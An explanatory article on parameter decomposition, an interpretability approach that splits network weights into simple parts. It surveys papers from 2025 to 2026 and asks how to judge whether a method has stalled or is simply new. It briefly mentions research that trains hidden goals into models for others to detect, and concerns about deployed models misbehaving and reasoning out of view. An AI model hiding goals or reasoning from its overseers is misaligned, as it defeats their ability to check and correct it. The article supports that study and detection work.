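# Parameter decomposition, and how to tell a stalled interpretability method from a young one

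## What parameter decomposition is and how far it has been taken

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that rewrite a trained neural network's weights as a sum of simple parts, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how networks compute their outputs. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach that January in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, where they decomposed toy networks with 50 neurons. By the autumn of 2026, researchers had used later methods to decompose a complete small language model and individual pieces of a model more than a hundred times larger. Nobody has yet published a decomposition of anything close to the largest models in use. It is hard to judge whether that gap counts against the approach or only reflects its age without knowing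 what the methods do and which models people have tried them on.

### Weights, activations and superposition

A neural network turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic on lists of numbers. Its *weights*, or parameters, are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes for each input. The weights are arranged in tables called *weight matrices*. A layer multiplies the list of activations it receives by a matrix and passes on the result, usually after another step such as setting negative numbers to zero. The length of the list passed between layers is the network's *width*.

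Most language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. An *attention layer* moves information between positions in a text, so the activations at a pronoun can depend on a name several words earlier. It does this through several units that work in parallel, called *heads*. An *MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer* processes each position separately. One matrix expands the activations into a larger set of hidden units, called *neurons*, and another brings them back to the original width. Embedding matrices turn words into activations at the start of the model and activations into predictions at the end.

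Researchers mostly gave up reading such a network neuron by neuron because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, put this first among the observations that drove the field away from neurons, though their tests suggest that the mixing is rarer than the field supposed. The usual explanation for the mixing is *superposition*. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept gets a direction, which is a pattern across many neurons, and the directions can overlap a little. The overlaps do little harm as long as few concepts are present at once.

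### Why some researchers turned to the weights

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small separate network meant to undo superposition. It is trained on activations recorded at one point in the model, and it rewrites each list of activations x as a sum a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where the directions d come from a large learned dictionary and nearly all the amounts a are zero. The directions are usually called *features*, and researchers try to name a feature by looking at the texts where its amount is not zero. A *transcoder* has the same design, but it predicts the activations leaving a layer from those entering it, so it can stand in for the layer.

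Researchers have learned a good deal from both techniques about what networks represent. Some of the dissatisfaction came from people who had worked on them. Lee Sharkey, known for early work on sparse autoencoders, told Filan in the interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* that conceptual and practical problems with sparse autoencoders were one of the two sources of the first parameter decomposition paper.

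One problem is *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary trained on the same model returns more features, each narrower. According to Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, scaling up therefore describes the model at different resolutions. Braun and colleagues explain this with a thought experiment in which a layer only multiplies by one matrix. A transcoder can cover that single operation with a hundred specialized features or a hundred thousand, and its training score keeps improving as the number grows, so the method doesn't determine how many features to use. The parts in a parameter decomposition do not have this freedom, because they have to add up to a fixed set of weights.

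Researchers also have not agreed on what a feature is. Braun and colleagues consider three definitions. If any function of the input counts, then "cat or car" is as good a feature as "cat". If only properties that people can interpret count, the definition excludes concepts that people do not have yet. If a feature is whatever a large enough network would give its own neuron, the definition explains one network by appeal to another. They propose finding the separate mechanisms in the weights first, then defining a feature as any property of the input that activates a particular mechanism.

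Dictionary methods that work well on MLP layers have been hard to adapt to attention layers, where several heads can share one computation. Parameter decomposition needs no adaptation because it splits weight matrices, which attention layers also have.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) also object to the form of transcoders, which approximate a layer with simple functions that the layer itself does not contain. Even a close approximation does not identify which weights perform the computation, so it is a poor guide to editing those weights or predicting how the network will act on inputs unlike those studied.

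These are all reasons to try something else, and they come from the people who were building the earlier method, but none of them shows that decomposing weights works better. The two approaches also overlap. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition, and that weights considered without activations leave too many possible answers.

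### The shared aim, worked by hand

Write out all the weights of a network in one long list and treat the list as a vector θ. Parameter decomposition looks for vectors P₁, P₂, … of the same length, the *parameter components*, each proposed as one of the network's mechanisms. They should meet three conditions:

- they add up to the original weights, θ = P₁ + P₂ + …;
- any one input needs as few of them as possible to reproduce the network's output;
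- each is simple, in that it uses little computational machinery.

The usual measure of simplicity is *rank*. A rank-one matrix is the outer product of two vectors, uvᵀ. All it can do is take the dot product of the incoming activations with v and output u scaled by that number. A rank-two matrix does two such operations and adds the results.

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network does not use all its machinery on every input. Goodfire, where much of this work now takes place, gives the example in its *Paper Summary* of a model whose weights encode that Paris is the capital of France. Removing that knowledge should do no harm on a prompt that has nothing to do with France. If networks were not modular in this sense, there would be no separate parts to find.

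Four weights are enough to see how the conditions work together. Take the matrix W below, and suppose that the network only ever meets two inputs, a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1). Multiplying out, Wa = (4, 4) and Wb = (2, −2). Now split W like this:

```
     W      =      P1     +      P2

  [ 3  1 ]      [ 2  2 ]      [  1  -1 ]
  [ 1  3 ]  =   [ 2  2 ]  +   [ -1   1 ]
```

Both parts have rank one. P1 reads along (1, 1) and writes along (2, 2), while P2 reads and writes along (1, −1). On input a, P1 produces the entire output, (4, 4), and P2 produces (0, 0). On input b, P1 produces (0, 0) and P2 produces (2, −2). The output for each input therefore depends on only one part. Removing a part to see whether the output changes is called *ablation*. Ablation can also be partial. For example, halving P2 on input a leaves the output at (4, 4). All four entries of W take part in both jobs, so inspecting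 single weights would not have revealed this division.

Splitting W by columns looks more natural and does worse:

```
     W      =      Q1     +      Q2

  [ 3  1 ]      [ 3  0 ]      [ 0  1 ]
  [ 1  3 ]  =   [ 1  0 ]  +   [ 0  3 ]
```

These parts also have rank one and add up to W. But on a they contribute (3, 1) and (1, 3), and on b (3, 1) and (−1, −3), so both inputs need both parts. The column split therefore fails the condition on how many parts an input needs. Leaving W whole would meet that condition and the requirement that the parts add up to W, but the single part would have rank two instead of one, and we would learn nothing from it.

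The decomposition depends on the inputs as well as on the matrix. If the inputs had been (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, each would have needed only one part of the column split, but both P1 and P2. The singular value decomposition, the textbook way to factor a matrix, uses only W, so it returns P1 and P2 in either case. It also never returns more parts than the rank of the matrix, while a network with superposition may need more. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) recovered five parts from a matrix that compresses five inputs into two dimensions.

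Nobody can find the split by hand in a real network, so the methods start from random parts and adjust them by gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure also used to train networks. Most of them judge which parts an input needs by the effect on the whole network's output. Each full component has as many numbers as the network has weights, so a thousand components take as much memory as a thousand copies of the network. To save memory, the main methods since June 2025 learn *subcomponents*, which are rank-one pieces of a single weight matrix, like P1 and P2. A mechanism that spans several layers is therefore split into several subcomponents, which researchers have to group afterwards.

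Later papers spell out a further condition, *mechanistic faithfulness*. It requires that removing any combination of the parts a method labels unimportant, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged. If two parts cancel each other on some input, for example, removing both changes nothing but removing either one alone changes the output, so neither is unimportant. The newest variants relax the requirement that the parts add up to the original weights. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) leave whatever their chosen inputs do not use in one undivided remainder. Cao and colleagues train their parts to reproduce what a matrix does to real activations, but not to add up to the matrix itself.

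### The record from January 2025 to September 2026

The first tests used toy networks, for which researchers knew roughly what mechanisms to expect. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, then applied the method to GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, but they used only two sentences about athletes. The table lists the largest model in each paper.

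| Date | Method | Source | Largest model | How much of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Attribution-based (APD) | Braun and colleagues | Toy network, 50 neurons, width 1,000 | All MLP weights, about 100,000 |
| June 2025 | Stochastic (SPD) | Bushnaq and colleagues | Toy network, 51 neurons over three layers, width 1,000 | All MLP weights, about 100,000 |
| November 2025 | Stochastic (SPD) | Christensen and Smith | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | Parts active on two sentences |
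| May 2026 | Adversarial (VPD) | Bushnaq and colleagues | Four-layer language model, 67 million parameters | All 24 attention and MLP matrices, about 28 million weights; not the embeddings |
| July 2026 | Targeted (tPD) | Vigouroux and Sharkey | Twelve-layer language model, 85 million weights besides embeddings | Parts used on two prompts |
| September 2026 | Activation-supported (ASPD) | Cao and colleagues | Qwen-3-8B, 8 billion parameters | One attention matrix |

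Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) describe a closely related method in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. It also looks for directions in weight space, but it decomposes gradients (how the output would change if the weights changed) instead of the weights themselves. In April 2025, they applied it to one attention block of an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories.

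Model size alone is a misleading guide to how far parameter decomposition has been taken. Cao and colleagues decomposed a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix from Qwen-3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. That matrix has about 17 million weights, roughly 0.2 percent of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed more weights, 28 million, in a network less than a hundredth the size of Qwen-3-8B. The paper by Cao and colleagues also decomposes one matrix each from GPT-2 small and Google's Gemma-2-2B.

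Decomposing a whole network also tests different things from decomposing a single matrix. When the whole network is decomposed, a researcher can trace a computation through the components to the output, and errors in early layers can grow in later ones. When only one matrix is decomposed, the rest of the network is unchanged. This can show that a method handles the richer activations of a large model, but not whether hundreds of matrices decomposed this way would still work together. Targeted decomposition traces a computation through the layers, but only for chosen inputs. The common claim that parameter decomposition runs only on toy and small models is therefore still correct for whole networks but out of date for single matrices.

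Only a few people have done this work. Sharkey is an author of four of the six papers in the table. The core group, which also includes Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun, started at the nonprofit Apollo Research and later moved to Goodfire. Cao and colleagues, at the University of Florida, work outside this group.

By any count, parameter decomposition is still far from the size of frontier models, the most capable ones that companies build. Goodfire says language models range from millions to trillions of parameters, and one trillion is about 15,000 times 67 million. The May 2026 forum post announcing VPD, which shares the paper's title, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, nonetheless called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". Two months later, Vigouroux and Sharkey were more cautious, describing even their twelve-layer model as "tiny by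 frontier-model standards" and warning that going further might bring unforeseen problems.

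## How to tell a failed method from a recent one

Parameter decomposition has only been used on networks much smaller than frontier models. That could mean the method breaks down on bigger networks, or that it is less than two years old and hasn't been scaled up yet. Telling these apart requires looking at what people attempted and what happened when they did. It helps to decide how to judge those attempts before looking at the results, since it is easy to choose a standard afterwards that favors the answer one already likes.

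### Four reasons for a missing result

A method that has no result on large models may be in any of four states:

- *Stalled*: researchers have made serious attempts at a larger scale, the attempts have failed, and no revision has repaired the failure.
- *Too recent to judge*: serious attempts have begun, but there have been too few of them to show much either way.
- *Untried*: nobody has made a serious attempt, so the lack of a result says little.
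- *Superseded*: researchers no longer pursue the method because another approach does the job, whether or not the method would have scaled.

Much depends on what counts as a serious attempt. At a minimum, the researchers should have adapted the method to a larger model and had enough computing power to finish the training. Running a toy-model script on a large network for an afternoon, with the settings that worked for 50 neurons, does not count.

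A method's status can also depend on the size of the model. VPD has worked on nearly all of a small language model, which makes it a candidate for success at that size, but nobody has published an attempt to do the same for a model with billions of parameters.

A superseded method can look just like a stalled one, because in both cases the papers stop. SPD replaced the first parameter decomposition method, APD, within five months. APD's memory needs make it doubtful that it could have handled a large model, but once SPD was available, nobody had to test this.

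### How much a missing result counts

Statisticians meet the same difficulty in medical trials. When a five-year trial ends, some patients are still alive, and the researchers know only that these patients survived for more than five years. Statisticians call such survival times *right-censored*, because observation stopped before the patient died. Recording the survivors as having died on the last day would make the treatment look worse than it is, and assuming they would never die would make it look better.

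A method that has not yet worked on a large model is like a patient who is still alive when a clinical trial ends. If it ever does work on one, it will have taken longer than its present age. But the method may never scale, whereas every patient eventually dies. A trial also has hundreds of patients, whose deaths show how long people with the disease usually live. A single method has no such comparison group unless someone decides which other methods are similar enough to form one.

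A wait without results should lower confidence in a method if results would have raised it. The probability someone gives a hypothesis before a search is an average of the probabilities they would give it after finding something and after finding nothing, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If finding something would raise the probability, finding nothing has to lower it. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore wrong if taken literally.

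The drop can be tiny, however. *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (Sober, 2009) measures the strength of evidence by a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Its main example is the search for fossils intermediate between two species. Finding one would strongly support common ancestry. But few organisms fossilize, and people find only some of the fossils, so a search would probably come up empty even if the two species shared an ancestor. An empty search therefore counts only slightly against common ancestry. Similarly, suppose a scalable method had only a 5 percent chance of producing a large result by now. Someone who has seen no such result should lower their estimate that the method scales from 50 percent to about 49.

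Sober's paper also gives the example of a net that cannot hold fish shorter than ten inches. If that net catches only long fish, the catch is no evidence that the lake has no short ones. Journals and preprint sites are a little like this net, because researchers publish successes more readily than failures. If no failures at some scale are in print, nobody may have tried, or several groups may have tried and given up without publishing, so readers can easily mistake a stalled method for an untried one.

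Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that this probabilistic view does not fit the sciences of the distant past, where researchers use the absence of evidence even when they hardly expected to find any. Brewer thinks they are right to, because the gap gives them a framework for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses around the main one. A failed decomposition can serve the same purpose. The main hypothesis is that the network divides into simple parts, but the test also relied on assumptions about the number of parts, the training settings and the length of the run, and researchers can check each of these. Brewer's account is more useful for deciding what to do next, and Sober's for deciding how much to believe the main hypothesis in the meantime.

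### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for parameter decomposition or for any other interpretability method.

Start with a 50 percent probability that a method can scale to the largest models. If it can, assume that the first successful result arrives at a constant rate, so that each month without one is followed by a month with the same chance of bringing one. Let m be the median wait in months, the time by which half of all scalable methods would have succeeded. The chance that a scalable method still has no result after t months is then 2^(−t/m). For a method that cannot scale, the chance of having no result is 1. Bayes' rule combines these:

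```
                        0.5 × 2^(−t/m)
P(can scale)  =  ----------------------------
                    0.5 × 2^(−t/m)  +  0.5
```

The first parameter decomposition paper came out in January 2025, about 22 months ago. With a median wait of 24 months, 2^(−22/24) is about 0.53, and the probability that the method can scale falls to 0.53/1.53, or about 35 percent. The table shows how this probability changes with the assumptions.

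| Assumption | Chance of no result so far if the method can scale | Probability that it can scale |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait of 12 months | 0.28 | 22% |
| Median wait of 24 months | 0.53 | 35% |
| Median wait of 48 months | 0.73 | 42% |
| Nobody tried | 1 | 50% |

The estimate ranges from 22 to 42 percent, depending on a median that nobody knows. If nobody tried, a scalable method and an unscalable one would both have produced nothing, so the estimate stays at 50 percent no matter how many years pass.

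Suppose that researchers ran one proper test and the method failed. Suppose also that a scalable method would fail this test half the time, because first attempts often go wrong, and an unscalable one would fail it 95 percent of the time. The failure would then lower the estimate from 35 percent to about 22 percent. The likelihood ratio for the failed test is 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, the same as for the entire 22 months of waiting.

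A less informative test changes the estimate much less. If a scalable method would have failed 90 percent of the time, for example because the researchers had too little computing power, the estimate drops only from 35 to 33 percent. If the failed test was the only attempt anyone made during the 22 months, it explains why there is no result, and counting the wait as well would count the same evidence twice. Starting from 50 percent and using the test alone gives 34 percent.

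Partial successes raise the estimate. Suppose the method passed a test at an intermediate size that 80 percent of scalable methods and 40 percent of unscalable ones would pass. The estimate would then rise from 35 percent to 51, offsetting the whole drop from the wait. Attempts and their outcomes therefore matter more than the method's age, which is only a rough proxy for how much people have tried.

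The constant rate is the assumption most likely to be wrong. The rate might rise as tools improve and more people join, or fall as researchers use up the easy ideas. If the median stays at 24 months, the estimate after 22 months is 36 percent with a rate that rises in proportion to time, and 34 percent with one that falls in inverse proportion to the square root of time. Both are close to the original 35 percent because all three versions have the same median and 22 months is near it. The choice of rate matters much more if about two more years pass without a result. At 48 months, the estimate is 20 percent with the constant rate, 6 percent with the rising one and 27 percent with the falling one.

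Progress in interpretability has not been steady. Sharkey (2025) recounts in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that researchers had noticed by 2016 that some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and by 2018 were treating this as a serious obstacle. They then made little visible progress until 2022, when a study of superposition in toy models set off a search for practical solutions, and sparse autoencoders soon followed. Someone who assumed a constant rate of progress would have been growing more pessimistic in 2021, shortly before progress picked up.

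The estimate also depends on when we start counting. Starting with VPD in May 2026 is reasonable, because researchers could hardly have decomposed a large model before they had a method that worked on a small one. Only six months have passed since then, which gives an estimate of 46 percent. But someone who restarts the count with every new version will never have to lower their estimate by much.

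### One method or a line of methods

Parameter decomposition has already gone through five named versions. Each is recent, and nearly every one can be excused for not having reached a large model. Judging each revision as a new method would make it impossible to conclude that any line of research has failed, while rejecting a whole line because one version failed would eliminate almost every new idea within its first year.

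Around 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos addressed this problem by proposing to judge a series of theories, which he called a *research programme*, instead of one theory at a time. A programme has a *hard core* of claims that its members do not give up, and a *protective belt* of assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. It is *progressive* if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of those come true. It is *degenerating* if the adjustments only explain away failures after the fact. When Uranus strayed from its predicted course, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to its calculated position. When Mercury also strayed, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it.

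Sharkey's post is a good guide to the hard core of parameter decomposition in 2025. He argues that mechanisms, not features, are the fundamental units of neural networks, and that researchers can find them by splitting up the weights. The protective belt, which researchers can change freely, includes how a method determines which parts an input needs, the kinds of ablation it uses in training and the rank it allows each part. A change is progressive in Lakatos's sense if the new version recovers mechanisms that the old one missed, or correctly predicts something about the network that nobody had checked.

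The requirement that the parts add up to the original weights is harder to judge. Sharkey argues that it probably lets the method avoid feature splitting and ensures that no mechanism is missing, since every part of the weights must belong to some component. One reader replied that this might leave a few components that researchers can explain and one big one that they can't. The targeted method has since relaxed the requirement, and the activation-supported method has dropped it. This may be sensible, but success for the activation-supported method would not confirm the advantages that Sharkey derived from the requirement.

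The main objection to Lakatos is that his account sets no time limit for abandoning a degenerating programme. Paul Feyerabend pointed out that such a programme may recover, so a scientist who stays with it is not irrational, however long it has been degenerating. Lakatos accepted that scientists could stay with a programme if they were honest about its record, but added that journals and funders could still reject their work.

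An idea that seems to be failing can take decades to recover. In 1815 the chemist William Prout suggested that every element's atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Better measurements put chlorine at about 35.5, and the idea seemed to be failing for most of the century. In the 1910s, chemists learned that elements are mixtures of isotopes, each with a weight close to a whole number. A funder who dropped Prout's idea in 1860 would still have been reasonable, because nobody then could have predicted what would rescue it or when.

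Lakatos's distinction can show whether a line of work is progressing or degenerating, but the decision to leave it also depends on what else researchers could work on. A researcher might give parameter decomposition a 35 percent chance of scaling and choose other work that looks better, without believing that the method has failed.

### Standards that people have proposed

Several people have tried to say when interpretability researchers should give up on an approach. Most of them were discussing mechanistic interpretability as a whole, or its goal of explaining everything a network does.

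Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that the field's track record should decide how much attention it gets. They describe several methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. One kind of saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that a model supposedly relied on, barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. A team at DeepMind spent months tracing one task inside Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but the explanation weakened when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that funders should scale the work down and plan as if it will not succeed.

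Hendrycks and Hiscott also have a theoretical argument. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could compress its behavior into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp without losing the rare cases that matter most for safety. This worry applies to parameter decomposition too, because a correct list of a million components might still be too long for anyone to use. But even if people couldn't use the list, the components might exist and a method might be able to find them.

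The track record of similar methods belongs in the starting probability. Someone who thinks most of them disappoint might start at 20 percent instead of 50, and after the same 22 months, with a median wait of 24, that would fall to 12 percent. How far to lower the starting point depends on how much parameter decomposition resembles the methods on the list. Most of those study activations or highlight inputs, and they failed for different reasons. The saliency maps did not depend enough on what the model had learned, which is a flaw in a model of any size. The problem in the Chinchilla study is closer to one of scale. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a competing approach, representation engineering, and describe its successes as partly their own work.

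Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a more practical test after changing their own research direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends measuring progress on *proxy tasks*, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for a goal involving future ones. For example, one group trains a hidden goal into a model, and another group tries to discover it. The team came to this view partly through its work on sparse autoencoders. It managed to run them on frontier models, but then gave them a lower priority because they were not useful enough to justify the effort.

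Nanda and colleagues suggest that researchers doing curiosity-driven work explore for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task on which the findings make a difference. They advise extending the period only once. Nobody could have developed parameter decomposition on that schedule if the first deadline had required a useful result on a large model. Nanda and colleagues do allow longer periods where feedback is slow, as in designing new architectures, and the two weeks can be a check-in instead of a deadline. They are stricter about toy networks and tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, which they consider too far from frontier models to be safe places to explore, and they expect projects that use them to make an especially convincing case. Most work on parameter decomposition so far has used such models.

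Some critics think that proxy tasks would end the most valuable research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* describes older work as a slow bet on understanding that will be useful in ways nobody can specify in advance, and calls the appeal to proxy tasks "quietly broken". A reply to the DeepMind post gives the example of Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their theories before working them out. That is a good reason not to demand practical benefits early, but Nanda and colleagues require less than the critics suggest, because they also accept a falsifiable prediction about what will happen when someone intervenes in a network. A parameter decomposition can meet that standard now, on a small model, if it correctly predicts the effect of removing a component.

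Sources differ on how pessimistic the DeepMind team is about full explanations. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, reports that the most ambitious version of the field that Nanda once hoped for is "probably dead". In its post, the team is less pessimistic and admits that more ambitious goals might still work with time and investment.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift. It used to focus on breaking models into interpretable components and describing how they interact, and now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its reasons include a growing need to investigate misbehavior by deployed models and a concern that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. These reasons would hold even if full decomposition were going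 well, so a large team's change of priorities is weak evidence that a method has stalled, though it may leave fewer people to try the method at scale.

Sharkey asks what parameter decomposition would need to do to be accepted. He divides mechanistic interpretability into a first wave, which studied neurons, and a second wave built on sparse autoencoders, which he thinks entered a crisis in 2025. He suggests that parameter decomposition might contribute to a third wave, but says it does "not yet constitute" one. He says that would first require more scalable and robust methods, experiments showing that the second wave's problems go away in practice, and a new scientific consensus. Sharkey is a leading developer of the approach, so he has reason to be hopeful, and he names no result that would persuade him to stop pursuing it.

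### Six questions for the record

These proposals and the calculation lead to six questions that someone can put to the published work.

1. Did anyone seriously try? This separates an untried method from the rest, and it is worth asking the researchers themselves, because failed attempts often go unpublished.

2. How does one fixed measure change as models get larger? A suitable measure might be how much worse a network predicts text when it keeps only the parts that a method considers necessary. If each paper chooses its own measure, a decline can go unnoticed. The measure also needs a baseline. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found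 signs of social emotion in a dead fish. A good score means little if an untrained network would get it too.

3. Does anyone know why the method failed? Running out of memory and finding that a network has no separable parts are both failures, but only the second goes against the central idea. A proposed cause becomes more believable if researchers fix it and the method then works.

4. Does the repair keep the original aim? Researchers can rescue almost any method by asking less of it. Explaining two prompts is easier than explaining a whole model, and it may be worth doing, but it does not count as explaining the whole model.

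5. How fast does the cost grow? If cost grows in proportion to size, decomposing a trillion-parameter model would cost about 15,000 times as much as VPD's decomposition did. If cost grows with the square of size, the factor is 225 million, and the method could be right about how networks work and still be useless on the largest ones.

6. Did the researchers' own predictions come true? Predictions made in advance are hard to adjust afterwards. In June 2025 Sharkey wrote that a paper with progress on robustness and scale was coming soon, and SPD appeared that same month. His claim that parameter decomposition can probably avoid feature splitting asks much more of the method, and researchers can test it by giving the method more and more components and checking whether it keeps dividing the same mechanism into smaller pieces.

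## Toy models with known mechanisms: attribution-based parameter decomposition

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) was the first of these methods. Its developers tested it on networks so small that they thought they knew the correct decomposition beforehand. Nobody can check a decomposition of a language model that way. Even for the small networks, the correct decompositions were harder to determine than they had seemed, and in July 2026 researchers were still repairing one of the test networks.

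### How APD works

APD works with C full-size parameter components, P₁ to P_C. Braun and colleagues adjust them together by gradient descent to reduce three penalties, or *losses*.

The *faithfulness loss* makes the components add up to the network's weights θ. It is the average squared difference between the two:

```
L_faithfulness  =  mean over all weights of ( θ − (P₁ + … + P_C) )²
```

The next loss depends on which components an input x needs. Testing this exactly would mean running the network with every possible combination of components removed, and 130 components have about 10³⁹ combinations. APD instead estimates each component's effect with a *gradient attribution*. The gradient of an output f_o is a list of how fast f_o changes as each weight changes. Multiplying it entry by entry with P_c and adding up the results estimates how much f_o would change if P_c were removed. APD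 squares this estimate, averages it over all the outputs and takes the square root:

```
A_c(x)  =  √( mean over outputs o of ( gradient of f_o(x) · P_c )² )
```

APD then keeps the components with the highest scores and drops the rest. Users choose k, the average number of components to keep per input. Because k is averaged over a batch of inputs (a rule called *batch top-k*), one input can keep three components while another keeps none. In one experiment, k was 1.28 and each batch had 2,048 inputs, so APD kept the highest 2,621 of about 266,000 scores.

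Next, APD runs the network a second time on each input, using only the sum κ(x) of the components it kept. The *minimality loss* measures how far the output is from the original network's:

```
L_minimality  =  distance between f(x) with weights θ and f(x) with weights κ(x)
```

Reducing this loss trains the kept components to reproduce the network's output for that input without the others. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also trained the second run to match some of the network's internal activations, because different computations can produce the same output.

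The *simplicity loss* favors components of low rank. Rank itself is no use for gradient descent because it moves in whole steps, so APD uses singular values, which are the strengths of the rank-one pieces that a singular value decomposition produces. It raises each singular value λ of each kept component to a power p, which was 0.9 or 1 in the main experiments, and adds them up:

```
L_simplicity  =  sum over kept components and their matrices of |λ|^p
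```

The total loss is L_faithfulness + β L_minimality + α L_simplicity, where β and α set how much the last two count.

The two-by-two matrix W from the first section shows which decompositions these losses favor. On input a, P1 contributes (4, 4) and P2 contributes nothing, so their attributions are 4 and 0. On input b, they are 0 and 2. With k = 1, APD keeps P1 for a and P2 for b, and the minimality loss is zero. If W is split by columns instead, both parts have attributions of about 2.24 on a, and dropping either one leaves a mean squared error of 5. Keeping W whole also gives a minimality loss of zero, but its singular values are 4 and 2, so with p = 1 its simplicity loss is 6 on every input. Splitting W into P1 and P2 lowers the simplicity loss to 4 on a and 2 on b.

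These losses test only one ablation per input, with all the dropped components removed at once. Braun and colleagues explain why that is not enough. Someone could combine unrelated expert networks, each good at one task, with a final component equal to θ minus all of them. The components would add up to θ, and one expert would be enough for each input, but the components need not resemble anything inside the original network. The paper's definition of an inactive component therefore already includes the condition that later papers call mechanistic faithfulness. When a reader of the announcement post, *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, worried that a future version might learn mechanisms the network does not have, the reply cited this definition. However, APD does not enforce the condition during training and relies on the attributions to come close to meeting it.

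### Why shorter descriptions should find mechanisms

Braun and colleagues derive the minimality and simplicity losses from the *minimum description length* principle, which prefers the explanation that takes the fewest bits to write down. For each input, the description has to list the active components. Naming one out of C takes log₂C bits, and α bits are needed for each rank it has:

```
bits(x)  =  sum over active components of ( log₂C + α × rank )
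```

Suppose there are 1,024 components, so that naming one takes 10 bits, and that α is 8. Listing two active rank-one components separately takes 36 bits, while merging them into one rank-two component takes 26. On an input that needs only one of them, the separate version takes 18 bits and the merged one still takes 26. Merging therefore saves 10 bits when both are needed and adds 8 when only one is, so it shortens the average description if the two appear together on more than about 44 percent of the inputs that use either.

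How finely APD splits a network depends on α, which someone has to choose. At zero, everything merges and APD returns the original network, while a very large α splits everything into rank-one pieces. Filan asked Sharkey why the principle could not at least choose the number of active components automatically. Sharkey answered that other quantities, such as how much error to accept, have to be fixed first, and that a range of reasonable trade-offs might be the best one could hope for.

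### Features in superposition

The first test used a toy model of superposition that Anthropic researchers had developed. It squeezes a list of features x through a narrower layer and tries to recover the list on the other side:

```
output  =  ReLU( WᵀWx + b )
```

*ReLU* sets negative numbers to zero, and b is a list of constants. Braun and colleagues trained one version with 5 features and a middle layer of width 2, and another with 40 features and a middle layer of width 10. Each feature was present in 5 percent of inputs.

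The expected mechanisms follow from the equation. If only the third feature is present, Wx depends only on the third column of W, and setting the other columns to zero barely changes the output. A matrix that keeps one column of W and sets the rest to zero has rank one, and these matrices sum to W. APD should therefore return one component per column.

APD recovered the columns of W with small errors. The cosine similarity between recovered and true columns, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, averaged 0.998 in the smaller model and 0.996 in the larger one. But the recovered columns were too short, at 89 and 94 percent of their true length. The components still added up to W, so the missing length had to be in other components. Braun and colleagues suspect that overlap between features creates noise in the output, and that each component picks up a little of the other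 mechanisms to reproduce that noise.

The smaller model also needed an adjustment to how APD computed attributions, which did not help anywhere else. Sharkey told Filan that the larger model was easier but still "pretty hard" to get right.

### More functions than neurons

The next network had 50 neurons and had to compute 100 functions, a setup Braun and colleagues named *compressed computation*. It takes 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1 and usually zero, and for each input xᵢ it should return xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A fixed random matrix first spreads the inputs over a list of 1,000 numbers. The neurons take this list as input and add their outputs to it, and the transpose of the same matrix then converts the list into 100 outputs. Since the list already carries xᵢ, the neurons only have to compute the ReLU terms.

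A simple solution would give 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignore the other 50. The trained network had a lower error than this solution would and handled all 100 functions about equally well, using several neurons for each. Braun and colleagues therefore expected 100 mechanisms, one for each function.

They began with 130 components because some become permanently inactive during training. To compare the result with the network, they measured how much each neuron contributes to each function by multiplying how strongly it reads the function's input by how strongly it writes to the function's output. For every function, there was a component that used the same neurons as the network, though again somewhat too weakly.

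They then removed half of the components at random. The output usually changed little if the components for the active inputs remained, but the error rose sharply if those components were removed. The exceptions came from components that also did part of a second function. Removing one of these caused a large error whenever that function was needed.

Changing k did not solve this problem. Inputs had one active feature on average, so with k at 1.28, APD often had to keep more components than an input needed, and it spread some functions over several components. With k at 1, it spread out fewer functions, but more components performed two complete functions.

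### Functions spread across layers

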